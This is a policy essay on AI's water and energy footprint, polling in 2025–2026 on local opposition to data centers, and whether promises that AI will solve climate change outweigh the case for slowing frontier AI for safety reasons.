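Data centers use water directly when they evaporate it to cool their equipment, and indirectly when the power stations that supply them do the same. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion more. Estimates of indirect use vary a lot, partly because researchers disagree about how much of the evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs to attribute to electricity generation.

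The direct figure alone leaves out most of the water. Adding the indirect figure includes it, but it is wrong to describe the total as water taken from the local supply, since the power station may be hundreds of miles away. Cooling without evaporation saves water on site but usually takes more electricity.

Fortune reports that by 2030, AI's water demand could equal the household use of 6 to 10 million Americans. That is 2–3% of the population, and homes use only a small part of the country's water.

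But national totals are a poor guide to the effect on a single town's water supply. Suppose a large data center campus evaporates a million gallons a day, about as much as 12,000 Americans use at home. That would roughly double household water use in a town of 12,000, but add only about 1% in a city of a million. The Cornell engineer Fengqi You told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centers' water use is "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive".

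### How small prompts and growing totals fit together

People who defend AI's energy and water use usually talk about a single prompt, while critics usually talk about the total. Both can be right, because a small amount per prompt can add up to a large total.

In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water. At 30 prompts a day, a year's electricity comes to

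0.24 × 30 × 365 ≈ 2,600 watt-hours, or 2.6 kilowatt-hours.

An average American home uses that much in a little over two hours. The water comes to less than 3 liters a year. Google's figure leaves out water used to generate the electricity, which would add about 12 liters at the American average, bringing the total to two or three toilet flushes. Skipping one short car trip a year would help the climate more than giving up text prompts.

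The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use today.

Google's figure is a median, though, so it doesn't reflect the heaviest uses. According to the IEA, generating video, reasoning at length and running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one agent's task uses 240, the median is still 0.24, but the average is 2.6, eleven times the median. The table uses invented numbers of heavy tasks to show how much energy one person, and a billion such people, would use in a year.

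| Daily use | One person, per year | A billion people, per year | Compared with all data centers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 text prompts | 2.6 kWh | 2.6 TWh | 0.5% |
| 30 prompts and 1 task using 1,000 times as much | 90 kWh | 90 TWh | 19% |
| 30 prompts and 20 such tasks | 1,755 kWh | 1,755 TWh | 362% |

The scenario in the last row won't happen at today's efficiency. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the tenfold figure applied to everything they did, they would have done about 15 times as much work (10 × 1.5). Major AI providers reported only three times as many active users, so most of the increase would have come from each user asking for more, or from training.

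Google's per-prompt figure excludes training. Schön and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They also warn of *rebound effects*, in which efficiency makes something so cheap that people use more of it and total consumption rises. AI seems to fit this pattern so far.

### More worry than about meat or flying

Americans worry more about AI's environmental impact than about industries that emit far more. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) reports on a September poll of 3,154 adults. The emissions in the last column are rough global figures, not from the poll.

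| Industry | Very or extremely concerned | Emissions per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 41% | Under 0.2 billion tonnes (all data centers) |
| Meat production | 29% | About 6 billion tonnes (all livestock) |
| Air travel | 23% | About 1 billion tonnes |

AP-NORC asked about environmental impact, which could include water, land and noise as well as carbon. The public's ranking of AI would be much too high if it were based on carbon alone, but people may reasonably worry more about an industry that is growing quickly. They may also find it easier to object to a data center than to their own diet.

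By July 2026, concern about AI had reached 53%, while concern about meat and air travel was still only about 30%. Concern about AI rose most among adults under 30, from 38% to 60%. The share of Americans who expect AI to do the environment more harm than good rose from 33% to 47%.

### Opposition in 2026

Opposition to data centers grew even faster. The climate and energy news site Heatmap has asked registered voters several times whether they would oppose a data center near their home. In August 2025, 42% said they would, according to Common Dreams. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* reports that the share had reached seven in ten by May 2026. By August 2026 it was 75%, with 61% strongly opposed.

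Two other survey series suggest the same. Change Research (2026) asked about building data centers across the country. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports Pew surveys that asked whether data centers were mostly good or mostly bad in several respects.

| Answer | Earlier | Later | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose one near home (Heatmap) | 42%, August 2025 | 75%, August 2026 | 33 |
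| Oppose building them nationally (Change Research) | 14%, March 2025 | 53%, April 2026 | 39 |
| Mostly bad for quality of life nearby (Kennedy) | 30%, January 2026 | 49%, August 2026 | 19 |
| Mostly bad for the environment (Kennedy) | 39%, January 2026 | 54%, August 2026 | 15 |
| Mostly bad for home energy costs (Kennedy) | 38%, January 2026 | 50%, August 2026 | 12 |

Pollsters agree more on the direction of public opinion than on the level of opposition. In a July POLITICO poll, 53% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a local AI data center and 53% a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to a nuclear plant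 has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

Bove (2026) reports in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* that only 8% of data center opponents live near one.

### Carbon, or bills and noise?

Most opponents don't seem to be mainly concerned about carbon. In April, Gallup asked them to explain their position in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, including utility bills. Another 16% mentioned pollution, a category that included noise. Climate change wasn't among Gallup's main reported categories, although some people who mentioned energy may have had it in mind.

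Electricity bills have become a bigger concern since last year. In Heatmap's polls, the share of voters who blamed new data centers "a lot" for rising electricity prices rose from 28% in August 2025 to more than half in May 2026. That blame is partly misplaced, because the average price had already risen 21% in the two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and much of the increase comes from repairing old grids and, in the West, preventing wildfires. Data centers have pushed up prices in a few areas, most clearly in the PJM market, which covers much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. Where a grid has spare capacity, new demand can lower prices, according to the IEA.

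However, Gallup also found that worry about the environment predicts opposition to a local data center better than worry about energy does. Among people who worried about the quality of the environment, 78% were opposed, compared with 52% of people who didn't. The gap was much smaller for worry about the cost and availability of energy (73% against 65%). But a majority of people who weren't worried about the environment were still opposed, and people asked about a local building may take "the environment" to mean a river or a field more than the atmosphere.

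Politicians have noticed which complaints are common. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) reports that when New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced limits on data centers in July, she said that progress shouldn't bring "a higher utility bill, deleted water supply, or noise pollution", a list that doesn't include carbon.

### Climate campaigners and county meetings

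Climate groups joined the opposition to data centers before most of the public did. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, demanded a national moratorium on new data centers (Milman, 2025, in *More than 200 environmental groups demand halt to new US data centers*). Later that month, the Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups, closed. Its campaigns director, Saul Levin, turned to fighting AI data centers (Yoder, 2026, in *Climate activists take on a new foe*).

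The climate movement had lost most of its influence in Washington, and in data centers it found local fights it could win, alongside people who would never have joined a climate march. Blue Community's *Climate Activists take on Data Centers* (2026) quotes Evan Sutton, an anti-AI advocate who connects data center opponents with one another, as calling this "both an important fight and a strategic fight".

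The local campaigns cross party lines. In Montgomery County, Missouri, which reliably votes Republican, residents have sued the county to stop an Amazon data center. In Heatmap's May poll, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported a national halt to data center construction, even though the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, has urged lawmakers to regulate the industry (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026, *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*).

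New York went furthest in restricting data centers. Its legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June, but Governor Hochul, who had been skeptical of a statewide approach, instead issued an executive order on July 14 that pauses new *hyperscale* data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Maine's governor had vetoed a similar bill. By August, more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

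### Does this slow AI down?

People who want to slow frontier AI might welcome public opposition to data centers, whatever its motive. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) estimates that this opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. But five technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026. The stalled or blocked projects equal about a seventh of the spending expected for 2026.

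A rough calculation suggests how much time this buys. If AI computing grows by 50% a year, as the electricity use of AI-focused data centers did in 2025, and opposition permanently removes a tenth of capacity, the industry reaches any given level later by

ln(1/0.9) / ln(1.5) ≈ 0.26 years,

or about three months. Removing a quarter of capacity would delay it by about eight and a half months. Chips also become more efficient, so computing power probably grows faster than electricity use, which would make the delays shorter.

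For now, the true delay may be even smaller, because developers are also short of chips. The IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last through at least the end of 2027. While chips are the bottleneck, blocking a data center in one county mostly changes where the chips go. Developers can move to friendlier states or abroad, and Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) describes strong opposition as currently unique to the United States. A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid than a local one, but it would not cover China.

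A three-month delay could matter if the shortest forecasts of powerful AI are right. But opponents who block a data center don't choose which computing they delay. It could be an ordinary cloud service or a safety team's experiments as easily as the next frontier model.

### Allies with a different objection

The data-center movement offers ordinary people a believable action to take, which AI safety campaigns lack. They can go to a county hearing, and sometimes they win. Someone who has spent a year opposing a technology company's plans may also be more willing to hear about AI's other risks, though nobody seems to have tested this.

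But companies could answer most of what opponents told Gallup by paying for their own grid connections, recycling their cooling water and buying clean power, and none of this would make AI any safer. A model trained on solar power would be as hard to control as one trained on coal. Many voters would apparently accept such a deal. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* found early in 2026 that voters supported clean-energy data centers by a 25-point margin. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, so it had an interest in that result, but the right-leaning Rainey Center reached a compatible one. It found that voters became more supportive when they heard that technology companies had pledged to pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. An alliance with people who mainly object to their bills may therefore end once someone else covers the cost.

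Footprint arguments also go out of date quickly. In 2024 the *Washington Post*, working with researchers in California, reported that writing a 100-word email with GPT-4 used about half a liter of water. Google's figure a year later was roughly 2,000 times smaller. The two aren't directly comparable, because the *Post* included water used at power stations and studied an older model doing a longer task. But if energy per task falls tenfold a year, any per-prompt energy figure will be about 100 times too high after two years. A safety advocate who repeats an old figure gives critics an easy error to correct, much as Wallace-Wells did with satellite data, and they may then doubt the advocate's claims about loss of control. Claims about local water supplies and total electricity use are much safer if they use recent data.

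Concern about AI's environmental impact also differs by party. In the 2025 poll, which the University of Chicago's energy institute ran with AP-NORC, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 13 points, the smallest for any industry in the poll (EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*). By July 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats and 4 in 10 Republicans were highly concerned, so the gap had roughly doubled in a year. In the same 2026 poll, the gap on whether climate change is happening was 37 points.

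Opposition to data centers is less partisan, with an 11-point gap between the parties on the national halt, but it could polarize in the same way. Trump vocally supports data centers, and *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports that attitudes grew more polarized in the first half of the year. If Republican voters come to see the fight as a climate campaign, advocates who joined it for safety reasons may have tied AI risk to climate politics without ever comparing the two.

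It's less clear whether public concern about AI's energy and water use is replacing concern about loss of control. Concern about AI rose on many subjects in 2026, and nobody seems to have run the reverse of Hoes and Gilardi's experiment on extinction headlines, which would show people headlines about water and electricity and then ask them about extinction. But lawmakers who have just regulated data centers may feel they have dealt with AI.

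The two causes do share some demands. Schön and colleagues want developers to assess a model's environmental and systemic risks before releasing it, and want independent auditors to replace companies' own reporting. Regulators could use much the same process to require evidence about loss of control. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. Those records would help regulators locate the largest clusters of AI chips, which they would need to do under any agreement to limit frontier training. Safety advocates can support both measures without claiming that a chatbot uses a bottle of water.

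## Does the promise that AI will solve climate change answer calls to slow it?

AI companies and their supporters often answer complaints about data centers by promising that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. The same promise can be used to argue against slowing AI for safety, because if it holds, slower AI would mean more warming. The promise has some merit, but it's a weak argument against slowing frontier AI, because the savings that researchers have estimated would come mostly from narrower models, and a year's delay would add very little warming.

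### From Altman's essay to the India summit

In September 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an essay that listed "fixing the climate" among AI's future "astounding triumphs", along with founding a space colony. A month later, Eric Schmidt said "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it" (Elsayed-Ali, 2025). According to Windows Central's *Former Google CEO says AI firms should build data centers*, Schmidt thought the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized" to meet them.

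Later versions of the promise are more measured. The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) called AI a "unique opportunity to manage the climate crisis". Mishra's *AI adoption in energy essential for transformation* (2025) reported on a survey published that October by Microsoft and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, in which 88% of leaders said that scaling up AI was critical to achieving energy goals. The IEA's *Casebook on AI in Energy*, compiled for the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, collects examples of AI reducing grid losses and heavy industry's energy needs. It presents them as a sign of what is possible under the right conditions, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will solve climate change.

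Schmidt was defending data centers against worries about their emissions. To work against a slowdown for safety, the argument needs three premises:

1. AI will cut emissions by a large amount.
2. Slowing AI down would delay those cuts.
3. The harm from the delay would outweigh the risk that a slowdown avoids.

### How much could AI save?

Two estimates from 2025 support the first premise. Both put the possible savings well above the emissions of all data centers.

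| Estimate for 2035 | Emissions avoided (billion tonnes a year) | Data center emissions (billion tonnes a year) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 1.4 | 0.35–0.5 | Existing uses of AI spread across whole industries |
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2–5.4 | 0.4–1.6 | AI makes clean technologies more efficient and more popular |

The IEA's figure of 1.4 billion tonnes comes from its Widespread Adoption Case, which covers only uses of AI that companies have already tried, such as finding methane leaks, choosing better routes for vehicles and controlling heating in large buildings. The scenario assumes that energy companies and their customers overcome many of the obstacles to adopting them. The IEA's *AI and climate change* warns that there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure this, and that the real effect in 2035 could be marginal. Even the full amount would be only about 4%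 of the energy sector's emissions. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia concluded that fears of AI greatly worsening climate change appear overstated, as do hopes that AI alone will solve it.

In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) looked at electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. They scored how affordable, attractive and accessible each clean technology is, judged how AI would change those scores by 2035, and used the history of similar technologies to convert the new scores into market shares. Their emissions estimates therefore depend partly on judgments such as how much AI will improve the taste of plant-based meat.

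Without AI, Stern and colleagues expect alternative proteins to take 8–14% of the market by 2035. In their most ambitious scenario, AI raises this to 27–50%, which saves up to 3 billion tonnes a year. More than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes therefore depends on people giving up meat and dairy much faster than they otherwise would. Another 1.8 billion comes from getting up to 20% more electricity out of the same solar panels and wind turbines. The 0.5–0.6 billion saved from cars comes mostly from people sharing vehicles. The underlying data aren't public.

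Stern (2024) wrote in *Green and intelligent*, a guest post on Google's website, that AI could "give us a chance to stay within 1.5℃". The later paper estimates that AI could close 36% of the gap between the expected emissions path and an ambitious one in these three sectors. That would be a big contribution, but most of the gap would remain.

### What the claims cite

In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the energy analyst Ketan Joshi checked 154 claims that AI reduces emissions, drawn from eight sources by the IEA, Stern's team, Google and Microsoft. He found that 26% of the claims cited a published academic paper, 29% cited company publications and 36% cited nothing.

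Some of the citations give little support for the claims. Google had said for years that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030, and repeated this to European policymakers in April 2025. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post in which the consulting firm BCG extrapolated from its experience with clients. Google also reported that its solar mapping tool would help its partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, but the footnotes show that this total includes emissions the solar panels would have avoided without the tool. The IEA's report, too, relies on a website with no named authors for its claim that AI cut a cruise company's fuel use by 5%.

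Environmental groups commissioned the review, and one of them overstated it. The headline of the Green Web Foundation's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* says 74% of the industry's claims are unproven. But a claim can be true without citing an academic paper, and the sample also included claims from the IEA and an academic article. Joshi also didn't examine the models that produce the totals in the table. The review is good evidence that companies document their claims poorly, but it doesn't show how much AI will reduce emissions.

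### Rebound effects and cheaper oil

Neither total accounts for rebound effects. Self-driving cars, for example, could use less fuel per mile and still raise emissions if they draw passengers away from trains and buses.

Economic growth could also cancel AI's energy savings, on a larger scale. In its April 2026 update, the IEA estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the energy that consumers worldwide use by 2035, but that faster growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1–4%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that growth could cancel most or all of the savings.

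AI also helps companies find and extract oil and gas. It can turn seismic surveys into models of an underground reservoir in hours instead of months, so companies drill fewer useless wells. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that widespread use of AI could cut the cost of a new deepwater oil project by up to 10%. Developing and operating such a project costs about $25 a barrel, so the saving would be up to about $2.50 a barrel.

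In 2025, for example, Kuwait's state oil company credited AI analysis with helping to place three offshore wells, according to S&P Global. The company expected the first to open up reserves equal to three years of the country's production. At roughly 2.5 million barrels a day and 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide a barrel, burning that much oil would release about 1.2 billion tonnes, close to a year of the savings in the IEA's scenario. This comparison overstates AI's effect on emissions, because the company might have found the oil anyway, and some of it will replace oil from elsewhere.

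The industry also uses AI to reduce pollution. The IEA estimates that continuous monitoring for methane leaks could avoid the equivalent of 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Some investment in new oil supply will be necessary even if demand falls, because output from existing fields falls faster. But oil companies have an obvious reason to use AI to produce more, while many climate-friendly uses need a regulation or a subsidy before anyone pays for them.

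### Which AI does climate work need?

The second premise treats AI as one thing that governments can only speed up or slow down. The journalist Karen Hao compares this to using the word "transportation" for both a bicycle and a rocket, and then citing the benefits of bicycles as a reason to build rockets. David Rolnick, who co-founded the nonprofit Climate Change AI, similarly says that the systems useful for climate work mostly aren't the energy-hungry ones, and that "we can have the former without the latter".

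Joshi's count supports them. Of the 154 claims, 150 were about narrow systems, such as models that predict wind speeds or recognize plants in satellite images. Only four involved general chatbots and similar tools, and all four came from a 2023 Microsoft document. (Joshi counted a chatbot trained only on IPCC reports as narrow, so the line isn't perfectly clean.)

Even AI that invents materials can be fairly small. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States used AI to generate 120,000 candidates for a type of material that can capture carbon dioxide. Chemists had made about 100,000 materials of that type in the previous 50 years. The IEA notes that ordinary cloud computing is enough for this kind of work.

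A rule that limited only the training of the most capable general models would not affect these systems, but a cap on all AI chips or all new data centers might.

Energy companies aren't waiting for better models, either. When the IEA surveyed them, they named a lack of digital skills as the most important barrier to using more AI. They also cited scattered data and old, unconnected equipment. A supporter of fast AI progress could reply that coding agents can supply the missing skills. That's plausible, but agents already on the market can do much of this work, and they would remain available during a pause on training new ones.

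### Could research agents invent the solution?

A better reply is that these estimates count only what AI can do now. A general research agent might design a working fusion reactor, a much cheaper battery or a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at low cost. This is more credible than it was when Altman and Schmidt spoke, because AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Those results were a major reason for Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of 2030. Joshi's count is weak evidence about such agents, because the documents it covers date from 2023 to 2025.

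Cheap inventions can also spread without much political support. Solar power spread in places with weak climate policies because its price fell so far. If Schmidt is right that countries aren't organized enough to meet their goals, a clean technology that is cheaper than coal may do more good than another treaty.

A computer can check a mathematical proof soon after an AI system writes it, whereas a battery has to survive years of testing. The IEA thinks AI could find new battery materials up to ten times faster. But carmakers want fewer than ten defective cells per million, and proving that a factory can meet that standard takes several years, sometimes a decade. The two main cathode materials in today's electric cars each took about ten years to go from discovery to large-scale sale.

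The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* finds that energy technologies took over 30 years on average to get from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach the mass market. If AI cut the first stage to three years and left the second unchanged, a technology invented in 2027 would reach the mass market in 2050. AI can speed up the second stage too, for instance by spotting faults in battery factories, but it can't issue permits or persuade a town to accept a power line.

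Carbon removal also needs someone to pay for it. Better materials would lower the cost, but a company that takes carbon dioxide out of the air and buries it has little to sell unless a government taxes emissions or buys the service. The world now captures only about 50 million tonnes a year, or 0.1% of the energy sector's emissions.

### What a year's delay would cost

The third premise can be tested with the IPCC's estimate of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose a slowdown postponed all the savings in the IEA's scenario by a year. The extra warming would be

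0.45 × 1.4 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0006°C.

A far more generous assumption is that advanced AI would end all carbon dioxide emissions on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then add another year of emissions at the current rate, which would cause about 0.02°C of warming.

The harm from this delay can be compared with the risk of extinction. The IEA expects about 2.4°C of warming by 2100 under policies in force in late 2024, and the delay's 0.02°C is about 0.8% of that. If the delay caused 0.8% of the 19 million climate deaths calculated earlier from the World Health Organization's figure, it would cause roughly 160,000 deaths. In expected deaths, that equals a 0.002% chance of extinction for a population of 8.2 billion. A one-year slowdown that reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.002 percentage points would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused.

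The calculation is crude, since climate deaths don't rise in strict proportion to temperature and the WHO figure leaves out many causes. But even if the true toll were 100 times higher, the threshold would be only 0.2%, far below Paul Christiano's estimate of the risk of an AI takeover within a year. Anyone who agrees with Yann LeCun that the total danger is below 0.01% could reasonably accept the third premise, but then the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is and has little to do with climate change. A ten-year pause would also do ten times as much harm, which would be serious if AI could have ended emissions.

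The first premise and the third are in tension. AI that only improves grids and batteries might be fairly safe, but it would leave most of the problem unsolved. AI that could redesign the world's energy system and get it built within a few years would need great scientific ability and a lot of control over factories and infrastructure. That ability and control would also make it hard to stop if it had the wrong goals. The case for making sure AI is safe first therefore gets stronger as its potential to help the climate grows.

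### Making caution look harmful

The promise is clever as communication because it makes people who want to slow AI down seem responsible for future floods and heat waves. Fossil fuel companies never had such an argument, because they couldn't plausibly claim that burning more oil would solve global warming. They could say instead that cutting emissions would eliminate jobs, and they could promise to capture carbon later.

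The promise also gives people an excuse to delay action on climate. Joshi calls it "tactical fatalism" when technology leaders such as Schmidt declare climate goals unreachable. If the goals are out of reach and AI will solve the problem later, there is less reason to build clean power for data centers now. Schmidt (2026) has since given more practical advice, arguing in March that big technology companies should supply their own power, because many Americans believed that AI was raising their electricity bills.

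AI safety advocates who compare AI risk to climate change make it easier for opponents to reply that AI will solve climate change. When an advocate says that AI risk deserves the same urgency as climate change, an opponent can answer that anyone who cares about the climate should want AI sooner. Comparing AI to engineered pandemics wouldn't invite that answer, though an opponent could still promise that AI will lead to new vaccines.

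The American public doesn't seem to believe the promise. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 15% of adults expected AI to be good for environmental protection over the next ten years, while 48% expected it to be bad. Among Democrats, who worry most about climate change, 12% expected it to be good, compared with 17% of Republicans. Even heavy users of AI were more than twice as likely to expect harm as benefit. The question was about the environment in general, so some people who expect harm may still think AI will help invent clean energy. No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing the promise makes people less willing to slow AI down.

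Opponents of a slowdown would probably persuade more people by citing medical research than by citing climate change. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of adults expected AI to be good for medical research and 16% expected it to be bad. Democrats and Republicans were equally hopeful.
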